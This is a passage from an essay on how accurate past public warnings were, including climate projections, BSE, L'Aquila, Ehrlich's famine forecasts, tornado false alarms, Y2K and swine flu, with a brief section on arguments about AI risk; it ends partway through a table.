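| Scenario C | Drastic cuts, with no net growth after 2000 | 0.15°C |
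| Measured | | 0.23°C |

Scenario B predicted too much warming mostly because it assumed that CFCs would keep building up, which the ozone treaty prevented. Scaled down to match the gases actually released, it gives warming of 0.20 to 0.22°C a decade, against a measured 0.19 to 0.21°C up to 2017. Pat Michaels, a climatologist who opposed limits on emissions, told Congress that the forecast had been wrong by 300 per cent, and showed a graph from which he had erased Scenarios B and C. Hansen had made this easier by telling senators that A was "business as usual", although in his scientific paper he called B "perhaps the most plausible" of the three.

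One good forecast could be luck, so Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). Ten matched the measured warming, four were too warm and three were too cool. To separate errors in the physics from wrong guesses about emissions, the researchers divided each projection's warming by its increase in trapped energy, then multiplied by the energy that a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap, about 3.7 watts per square metre. This gives the warming each model implies for a doubling, regardless of the emissions assumed. On this measure, 14 of the 17 agreed with observations.

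Of the seven misses on the simple test, four were too warm and three were too cool. Hansen's papers of 1981 and 1988 accounted for two of each. Schneider co-wrote one of the other two warm projections, and he wrote the remaining cool one with Rasool. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the test, now runs Hansen's old institute and is hardly a neutral judge, but anyone can repeat the comparison. It gives little support to the charge that modellers routinely exaggerated how much the world would warm.

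### A worst case becomes business as usual

The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for emissions. In 2011 modellers published four standard scenarios so that research groups could run comparable simulations. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed no climate policy, a tripling of carbon dioxide emissions and a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. The 8.5 is the extra energy trapped by then, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5's creators placed it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available and attached "no likelihood or preference" to it, according to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reported in 2013 that the scenario would lead to about 4.3°C of warming by late this century.

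Many researchers then called RCP8.5 "business as usual", so readers took its 4.3°C as a forecast of warming without climate policy. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. They estimate that the average no-policy scenario led to about 3.5°C by 2100, roughly a degree less than RCP8.5. The high scenario did not look absurd in 2011, because emissions had just grown by 30 per cent in a decade. But coal use then levelled off, and in 2020 Hausfather and Peters told colleagues in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the likely one.

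The climatologist Michael Mann objected in *Without action, how much will the Earth warm?* that Ted Nordhaus, co-founder of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank in California, had already relied on Hausfather's argument in a *Wall Street Journal* article that was dismissive of rapid emissions cuts. Nordhaus has since made a broader charge. In a 2025 essay on why he stopped being a "climate catastrophist", he argued that when the expected warming fell from about 5°C to 3°C or less, scientists and campaigners stayed just as alarmed and began to call 3°C catastrophic. That is a fair challenge, but Hausfather and his co-authors point out that the IPCC now rates the risks at any given level of warming as higher than it used to.

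The slogan about having "12 years" left began with another misreading. In October 2018 the IPCC reported that the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. *The Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". A few months later the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people feared the world would end in 12 years, a remark she later called partly sarcastic. The IPCC had given a deadline for meeting a target that diplomats chose, and had not said that disaster would begin after 2030.

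An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the slogan and the misuse of RCP8.5 as part of a campaign against doubt. Its author argues that climate policy never needed certainty, since people buy insurance against dangers they can't predict. But the author concedes that the activism "arguably, worked", because President Biden adopted the 1.5°C goal and signed large subsidies for clean energy. The subsidies also appealed for other reasons, such as factory jobs, so it is hard to know how much the deadline contributed.

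In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) dropped the RCP8.5 level of emissions as implausible. The new high scenario leads to about 3.3°C by 2100, and the medium one, which assumes current policies, to about 2.8°C. President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) points out that the IPCC had neither written the scenario nor admitted anything. The revision also removed the most hopeful scenarios, because the world can no longer avoid overshooting 1.5°C. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the revision, says in *The worst case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) that this leaves us "in a much worse situation than we were in 15 years ago".

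### The side of least drama

In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse, with Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer, argued that climate scientists tend to understate danger. They reviewed comparisons of past predictions with later events and found that the IPCC had underpredicted important changes more often than it had overpredicted them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it to the value scientists place on restraint and scepticism. An alarming claim has to meet a higher standard of proof than a dull one, and a researcher loses more if it turns out to be wrong.

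In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because nobody could model it well. Its scientists disclosed the omission, but many readers saw only the range. In 2013, with some of that acceleration included, the range was 26 to 82 centimetres. Leaving out a process because nobody can calculate it has the same effect as setting it to zero, even though it seems cautious. The National Academy's early ozone forecasts also went wrong by leaving out the reactions that were opening the Antarctic hole.

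Not every projection shows this bias. Hausfather and colleagues found that past temperature projections were about right. The models behind the IPCC's 2021 report were too hot on average, so the IPCC used other evidence to lower its projections. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* puts those models' warming since 1970 about 25 per cent above the measured rate. Their excess warming weakens an argument on the Australian blog Climate Code Red (2026), which cites them as a sign that official estimates of warming are too low.

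David Spratt, who writes that blog, brought the complaint to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2025. *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* (Spratt, 2025) draws on Brysse's paper and on a 2007 article by Hansen about sea level. In that article, Hansen named the "John Mercer effect" after a glaciologist who warned in 1978 that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. He remembered that colleagues who found Mercer alarmist had seemed more authoritative, although it wasn't clear who was right. This is one man's recollection, but Hansen had seen for himself in 1988 how colleagues treated a scientist who spoke early.

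In 2022 Luke Kemp of Cambridge University and ten colleagues asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, including the collapse of societies and human extinction. Kemp told Borenstein (2022), in *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say*, that extinction in the next century was highly unlikely, but that even a 1 per cent chance of a global catastrophe would be far too high. His co-author Tim Lenton compared studying such risks to aircraft safety, where planes land safely because engineers have studied how they might crash. Kim Cobb, a climate scientist at Brown University, replied that people hear talk of extinction as "doomsday mongering".

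Hausfather agreed both with Kemp's request for more study of extreme outcomes and with critics of RCP8.5, who complain that there has been too much. He told Borenstein that it makes sense to study catastrophes if researchers don't present the worst case as the most likely. Even the medium scenario has about a 2 per cent chance of 4°C or more of warming by 2100, because the climate may prove more sensitive than expected. Scientists leave out that risk if they report only the central figure of 2.8°C, and greatly exaggerate it if they call 4°C business as usual.

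### Beef and earthquakes

It will take decades to learn what cautious climate forecasts have cost, but two cases of official reassurance have already had a full reckoning.

British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. In February 1989 a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers repeated that the risk was remote but left out the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras, and the government's chief medical officer said that everyone could safely eat British beef. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new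 disease has killed 178 people in Britain. The government had millions of cattle slaughtered at a cost of billions of pounds, and other countries restricted British beef for a decade.

Lord Phillips, who led the public inquiry into mad cow disease, reported in 2000 that ministers had not lied. They believed the risk to people was remote and feared causing a panic. He called the campaign of reassurance a mistake that left people feeling betrayed. Most of the victims probably caught the human form of the disease before November 1989, when Britain banned the riskiest cattle organs from food, so franker statements in the 1990s would not have saved them. But Phillips found that officials had also failed to explain to the people enforcing the ban that these organs might be dangerous, and slaughterhouses applied the ban carelessly for years.

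Seven experts and officials met in L'Aquila, in central Italy, on 31 March 2009, after months of small earthquakes had frightened residents. In a tapped telephone call, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection agency, had called the meeting a media operation to calm people down. His deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. His reasoning was wrong because each step in magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32, so it would take almost 3,000 tremors of magnitude 4 to release as much as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3. An earthquake of that size struck six days after the meeting and killed 309 people.

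Many families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Relatives testified that some of the dead had stayed in bed because of the reassurances they had heard. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven men of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. Scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the prosecutors had charged the men with assessing the risk carelessly and giving false comfort. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld the result in 2015.

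It would have been honest to say that a cluster of tremors can make a large earthquake a hundred times more likely than usual and still leave the chance in any one week below 1 per cent. That chance is too low to justify evacuating a city, but a family in an old stone house might reasonably choose to sleep in the car.

### Who pays for the mistake?

The climate warnings led to policy. According to Grist's *A climate hero*, 68 per cent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect in the months after Hansen's testimony, up from 38 per cent in 1981, and members of Congress had introduced 32 climate bills by the end of 1988. Governments founded the IPCC that year and signed climate treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015. Fossil fuels still supply 87 per cent of the world's energy, against about 90 per cent in 1990. But Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate that policy and cheaper technology have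 cut the warming expected by 2100 by about 0.7°C.

The US government is now undoing its climate rules. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed the endangerment finding, its 2009 ruling that greenhouse gases threaten public health and the legal basis for those rules. It has also repealed standards for cars and power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the cost of the extra air pollution alone at about $780 billion. Courts have yet to decide whether the agency can abandon climate regulation altogether (Law360, *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*). In August, Chemnick (2026) reported in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* that a pending case might be delaying the next rollback.

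Exaggeration gave the Trump administration some of its arguments. A May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, criticized federal agencies for, among other things, using RCP8.5. Even Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of the scenario, thought the order described it badly (*What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*, 2025). According to Olohan's *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy*, in the conservative *Daily Wire*, the White House has also retired the 2023 national climate assessment over its worst-case scenarios. But Trump had called global warming a hoax long before most people had heard of RCP8.5, and the EPA based its repeal mainly on a narrow reading of the Clean Air Act. The rollback would probably have happened even if every scientist had used the scenario correctly.

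The harm from false reassurance is therefore better documented, and it fell mostly on the people who believed the reassurance, some of whom died. The known harm from overstating climate change has fallen mainly on climate scientists, whose opponents still quote the errors.

The difference depends on how the cost of a precaution compares with the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when p is greater than C/L. A misstatement does harm when it pushes people's estimate of p across that threshold. For a family in L'Aquila, C was an uncomfortable night and L was their lives, so the threshold was very low, and De Bernardinis's "no danger" pushed their estimate below it. With climate change, cutting emissions is worthwhile whether the world is heading for 3.5°C or 4.5°C, so the extra degree changed few people's answers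 about whether to cut them. It matters more to an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, who may waste a great deal of public money by using the wrong scenario. Nobody has held a public inquiry into sea walls that are too high, so overstatement may have done more harm than the record suggests.

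## Do failed predictions make people ignore the next warning?

An exaggerated warning might also do harm years later, if people remember that the disaster never came and ignore the next warning. Critics certainly remember the predictions of Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* with his wife Anne. He died in March 2026, and that November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that put his "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Two weeks later, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) and *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human* (Rotter, 2026), a post on a website sceptical of climate science, both attacked his record. Rotter thought Ehrlich should have said at some point in the past 25 years, "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong."

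### The famine that didn't come

Ehrlich's May 1968 book opens with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Later he allowed that optimists might be right. But in a passage reproduced in American Vision's *Left Needs Fact Checker*, he wrote that if the pessimists were right, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's", and that everyone should plan on that assumption.

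These fears were understandable, because India had just had two failed monsoons and was depending on American grain. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, notes that older scientists such as the oceanographer Roger Revelle had also warned that population might outgrow the food supply. But Indian farmers were already planting new high-yielding wheat, and the crop they harvested as the book went on sale was by far the country's largest ever. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia in the 1970s killed millions of people, not hundreds of millions. The world's yearly death rate has since fallen from about 12 per thousand people to about 8, while the population has more than doubled.

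In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

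Simon was partly lucky with the dates. Kovarik points out that the prices had risen in the decades before 1980 and rose again in the 1990s. In *The Bet* (2013), the historian Paul Sabin cites economists who reran the wager for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won in more than 60 per cent of them. In 1995 Ehrlich and Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare such as life expectancy. Each man was probably right about the trends he had chosen, so neither bet could have settled whether the growing population was heading for disaster.

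Ehrlich defended his forecast by saying that the new crops had only delayed famine. Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for developing them, said much the same in his Nobel lecture. In 2009 Ehrlich called *The Population Bomb* "way too optimistic" because it had underrated dangers such as climate change. But a warning about climate change is a different forecast, and even if it proves right, his prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s was still wrong.

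Critics have also made some of Ehrlich's statements sound more certain than they were. People often quote him as predicting that England would "not exist in the year 2000", and even Kovarik, who is sympathetic, presents this as a flat claim in the book. The prediction comes from a speech in London, where Ehrlich said he would take even money on it. That was still a very bad bet, but he was admitting a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

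### What the forecast helped to justify

The worst consequences came from the policies Ehrlich recommended. He wrote that when an Indian minister proposed sterilising every man with three or more children, the United States should have offered helicopters and surgical instruments. He also favoured ending food aid to countries he considered beyond saving, including India. If Washington had ended the aid because of his forecast of famine, that decision might itself have caused people to starve.

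In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government, which had suspended civil liberties, sterilised more than 8 million people. Demsas reports that officials sometimes required people to have the operation to get ration cards. In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (*Nature*, 2026), the geographer Danny Dorling argues that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged both this campaign and China's one-child policy, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. Dorling also credits the book with helping to make contraception and abortion more widely available.

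It is hard to say how much of the harm Ehrlich caused. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and President Johnson was pressing it to control its population before the book came out. In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly describes a network of foundations, aid agencies and governments that also pushed for population control. Ehrlich's book gave these policies a popular justification, but India might well have adopted them without it.

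The link to Ehrlich is even weaker for China. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the one-child policy largely to Song Jian, a missile scientist who met European control theorists in 1978 and brought back their methods for calculating an ideal population. Another famous warning, *The Limits to Growth*, had strongly influenced the ideas he picked up.

### Dates that nobody predicted

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. They wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, officials and academics. They built a computer model, World3, that linked population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources, and ran it from 1900 to 2100 under different assumptions.

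| Assumption | What happened in the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing important changes (the "standard run") | Resources become scarce and expensive, industry shrinks, and population falls during the 21st century |
| Twice as many resources | Industry grows for longer, then pollution brings a collapse |
| Ample resources, pollution controls, higher crop yields and better birth control | The collapse comes later, but still before 2100 |
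| The same kinds of technology, with population held steady from 1975 and industrial capital from 1990 | No collapse by 2100 |

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits "within the next one hundred years", or by 2072. None of the book's model runs showed civilisation collapsing before 2000. Yet critics have often claimed that the book predicted gold would run out by 1981 and oil by 1992.

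Those dates come from a table of how long known reserves would last. A reserve that would last s years at the current rate of use will last only ln(1 + rs)/r years if use grows at a rate r each year. For oil, s was 31 years and r was 3.9 per cent, which gives 20 years, hence 1992. The next column assumed five times as much oil and gave 50 years. The table was meant to show that exponential growth uses up even a very large reserve quickly, since five times the oil would last only two and a half times as long.

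The first column was a poor guide to scarcity, though the critics were wrong to treat it as a forecast. Oil companies look for only as much oil as they expect to sell in the next few decades, so known reserves grow as they search for more. The world has burned more than a trillion barrels since 1972, over twice the reserves in the table. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex showed that the model's collapse depended on similar assumptions. They could avoid the collapse by assuming that technology and the discovery of resources would improve every year.

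Later checks of the model have not settled whether it was right. The physicist Graham Turner in 2008 and the analyst Gaya Herrington in 2021 compared it with real data, and both found a fairly good match with runs that end in decline. But most of the runs look alike until about 2020, so a match up to then is little evidence of whether a collapse will follow. *The Limits to Growth* is therefore a weak example of a failed prediction, although people have cited it as one for 50 years.

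A precise date attached itself even more firmly to a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. They fitted a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population grows toward infinity. The authors gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, on the condition that population kept growing as it had for two millennia. It did not keep growing that way, and the curve gives almost 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. A month before the predicted date, DeGeurin (2026) introduced the paper to a new generation of readers under the headline *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, which left out the condition.

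### Crying wolf about tornadoes

The fact that critics remember failed predictions doesn't show that anyone else has stopped listening to warnings. When people respond less to warnings after false alarms, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect. The best place to look for it is the United States, where about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with more and fewer false alarms, allowing for other differences. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people and injured between 14 and 32 per cent more. The effect is large, but the evidence is indirect because casualty records don't show who heard the warning or what they did.

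For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked residents, within a month of a real tornado warning, how they had responded. People in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to have acted. A rate ten percentage points higher was associated with an estimated drop of about 18 per cent in the odds of taking any protective action. But residents had little idea what their county's rate was. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who do not notice them, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result.

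In four surveys of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*) found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter or other precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. Nearly a third of the participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so if false alarms reliably made people complacent, the effect should have been easy to see.

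An experiment can test whether false alarms cause people to ignore warnings, which surveys can't show. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computerised aid. Leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night brought a large penalty. The researchers varied the rate of false alarms between groups. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the study had 354 participants and that the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice, but adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped.

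The reason for a false alarm seems to matter too. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that then failed to happen, and 35 per cent described a warning given without good cause, including some who thought the forecasters had lied. In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, sirens went off repeatedly when nothing was wrong. In Nautilus's *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor describes driving to the evacuation site each time and finding that nobody else was coming. A siren that goes off by mistake gives people no reason to believe it the next time, but a tornado warning usually comes with a frightening sky, so people can see why it was issued even if no tornado follows.

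In 1990 Iben Browning, a consultant with a doctorate in biology, predicted a 50 per cent chance of a major earthquake in the central United States around 3 December. Schools closed and television crews arrived, but no earthquake came. According to Trainor and colleagues, a 1998 study of the public's reaction found that the failed prediction had little effect on how people regarded later warnings.

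Global warnings differ from these because each usually concerns a new danger and comes from different people. The US Senate approved the ozone treaty with no votes against, after Ehrlich's last deadline for the famines had passed. His failed prediction evidently did not stop politicians from believing chemists, but it badly damaged his own reputation and gave critics an example to use against anyone they thought resembled him.

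Trying too hard to avoid false alarms can make forecasters miss real disasters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that American forecasters had raised their threshold for issuing a warning. Because their skill had not improved, they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter had calculated that the two kinds of error roughly balanced, so forecasters could not save lives simply by accepting more of one to reduce the other.

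### Counting false alarms again

In the European Environment Agency's review of 88 alleged false alarms, Hansen and Tickner accepted only four as real, which seems to suggest that there are few to worry about. They found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They then checked each case against the conclusions of international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If those bodies had reached no conclusion, they used national reviews, or individual studies if there were no national reviews.

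| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Regulation traded one risk for another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The share of false alarms depends on which cases we count. Of the 32 alarms that ended in regulation and a clear verdict on the danger, 4 were false, or one in eight. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also groundless, the share rises to 15 out of 43, or about a third, which is fairly close to Allan Mazur's finding that 13 of 31 health warnings were mistaken. The one-in-eight figure matters most to a government deciding whether to regulate, while the one-third figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe a newspaper story.

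Some of the verdicts are also questionable. Hansen and Tickner put mad cow disease among the unsettled cases, although British ministers had accepted in 1996 that it had probably killed people. They classed the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, which were not meant to be a representative sample of warnings.

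### Why good warnings usually come to nothing

Even a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would give mostly false alarms about rare disasters. If a disaster would cost a hundred times as much as preventing it, people should act whenever its probability is above 1 per cent. At a probability of 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 warnings will be false alarms.

The American swine flu campaign of 1976 shows that acting on a warning can be justified even when the probability of disaster is low. Officials expected the vaccine to cost about $135 million, and the influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent a loss of that size, it was worth paying for at any probability of a pandemic above 135/3,900, or about 3.5 per cent. This calculation leaves out the 33,000 Americans who died in the 1968 pandemic, which would lower the threshold, and the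 vaccine's rare side effects and the lawsuits over them, which would raise it. No pandemic came, but that alone doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

Suppose a scientist warns of ten unrelated disasters, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening by a certain date. The chance that none happens by its date is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. So even when the scientist is honest and accurate, all ten warnings will more often than not appear to have failed.

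Failed warnings are still evidence about the speaker. Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be calibrated, so that disasters he gives a 5 per cent chance happen 5 per cent of the time, or an alarmist, whose disasters really have a 0.1 per cent chance. Ten such warnings would all fail 60 per cent of the time if he were calibrated and 99 per cent of the time if he were an alarmist. After ten failures, the probability that he is calibrated is therefore 0.60/(0.60 + 0.99), or 38 per cent. If he had instead made a single prediction at 90 per cent and it had failed, the probability would be 0.10/(0.10 + 0.999), or 9 per cent.

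| The speaker's record | Chance that the speaker is calibrated | What the listener should believe when the speaker next says "5 per cent" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.6% |
| Ten warnings at 5 per cent, all uneventful | 38% | 1.9% |
| One prediction at 90 per cent, which failed | 9% | 0.5% |

The last column averages the two possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. If the precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1 per cent, the listener should still act after ten uneventful warnings, but not after the one failed prediction. It would take about 46 uneventful warnings at 5 per cent to damage credibility as much as a single failure at 90 per cent. Ehrlich's opening claim, that hundreds of millions of people would starve whatever anyone did, implied more than 90 per cent confidence.

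These figures apply only if the ten dangers are unrelated. Ten failed warnings based on the same mistaken theory are closer to one failure than to ten. The figures also apply only if the audience heard the probability. If newspapers report every 5 per cent warning as "scientists predict disaster", a careful scientist will seem to have failed as badly as Ehrlich.

### "They said that last time"

Critics of warnings about AI often argue that people have always predicted doom and have always been wrong, so they are wrong about AI too. The blogger Scott Alexander responded in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), whose title refers to old panics about coffee. A single mistaken panic shows only that panics can be mistaken. His main reply is that people have also worried about things that did happen, so the critic has to explain why AI is more like coffee than like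 those.

A long list of failures would be better evidence, but weaker than critics think. Suppose we found 20 past warnings that closely resembled the warning about AI, and all 20 had failed. If such warnings came true 14 per cent of the time, we would still see 20 failures in a row about one time in 20, so the list does not rule out a rate that high. A chance far below 14 per cent would justify expensive precautions when everyone alive could die.

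Critics can lower the number by adding more cases to the list, such as centuries of religious prophecies. But the more they add, the less the cases resemble computer scientists worrying about their own machines. Someone who is worried can also choose a convenient list, such as the many species that died out when a more capable one arrived. Both arguments depend mostly on the choice of list, which depends on what one already thinks about AI.

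A past without extinction is some evidence of safety, though another reply holds that it proves nothing, because anyone looking back must belong to a species that survived, however dangerous its past was. If a safe universe and a dangerous one each began with 1,000 civilisations, and nine in ten of those in the dangerous one destroyed themselves, all 1,000 would survive with a clean record in the safe universe but only 100 in the dangerous one. A survivor who didn't know which universe they were in should therefore put the chance that it is the safe one at about 91 per cent. Some philosophers reject this calculation, because a person could never have found themselves in a civilisation that had already died out.

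The critics can answer without settling that dispute, because most of the disasters on their lists would have left plenty of witnesses. Billions of people would have survived Ehrlich's famines, for example. The failure of such forecasts is therefore ordinary evidence that people who confidently predict catastrophes tend to overestimate them. That is a good reason to discount a confident prediction of extinction through AI, especially from someone whose earlier forecasts have failed. It is much weaker evidence against a scientist who puts the risk at 5 per cent, because most of the failed forecasts made a far stronger claim.

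## If the disaster does not come, was the warning wrong?

The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen, mostly for reasons unrelated to his warning, but people have prevented other disasters by acting on warnings. A prevented disaster looks afterwards like one that was never coming, which emergency planners call the preparedness paradox.

The absence of a disaster tells us little by itself about whether the danger was real. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that preparing for a real one would prevent disaster 90 per cent of the time. If a country prepares and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real falls only to 47 per cent. Now suppose a second country does not prepare, and that a real danger would cause disaster there 95 per cent of the time. If nothing happens there, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

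The best evidence of whether a warning was right comes from places that did not prepare. Near misses also help, because the harm begins before anyone stops it, as it did when the Antarctic ozone hole opened. If the forecasters stated what would happen without action, researchers can later check at least some of their assumptions.

### The Year 2000 bug

For decades programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. As Thomas (2017) explains, computer systems commonly just assumed that every date was in the twentieth century. In 2000, a program working out the age of someone born in 1960 might subtract 60 from 0 and get minus 60. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the worldwide cost of preparing at about $300 billion. Britain alone spent an estimated £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*

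When the date came, planes kept flying and the lights stayed on, but some systems did fail:

- A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them got the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.
- The Pentagon could not process pictures from some of its spy satellites for several hours, and full service took days to return.
- About 10,000 card readers in British shops stopped working in the last days of December, because they checked dates a few days ahead.
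- A New York man got a $91,000 late fee for a rented video, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*
- An Italian court clerk found that four convicted mafia killers had been due for release in January 1900, ERP Today's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?* reports.

Sceptics pointed out that countries that had done little had just as few problems. Maggie Parent, who worked on Y2K for the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, admitted in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* that the question was "plaguing all of us". The sceptics' favourite example was Italy, which started its national programme only in January 1999, when a minister apologised for the delay (The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*). Italy had supposedly spent just £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly found that this sum covered only the running costs of the national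 coordinating body.

Russia did do little to prepare for Y2K. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* argues that Russia depended less on computers and that its people were more used to coping when things went wrong. The Conversation adds that software companies sent their fixes worldwide, so even countries that spent nothing benefited from other people's work. This makes comparing countries that prepared with those that didn't unreliable, because hardly any country was truly unprepared.

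Comparisons within the United States are more damaging to the warning. Roughly 1.5 million small American businesses had made no preparations. On the first working day of 2000, the government agency that helps small businesses took about 40 calls about computer problems, which was close to normal. Most American schools had not finished their repairs by the previous September, and they also had few problems. Small organisations did benefit from corrected software, but they could have waited and fixed whatever broke.

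A bank or a tax office could not have waited as safely, because it ran millions of lines of its own code that no software company would correct. Engineers could also test what would happen without repairs by setting a system's clock forward. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in Michigan, the security system shut down and nobody could leave the building. The fault was real and the big repairs were probably worth making, but the predictions of general collapse were wrong, and a good part of the money went on systems that could have waited.

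### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill, and one died after leaving his sickbed for an overnight march. Tests found a swine flu virus related to the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. Thirteen soldiers had been ill with it, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. Nobody could find it spreading among people anywhere else.

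Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed what happened next for the government in 1978, in a study now available as the National Academy of Sciences' *The Swine Flu Affair*. They found that the danger grew more certain each time an official passed it on:

| Date | Who | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
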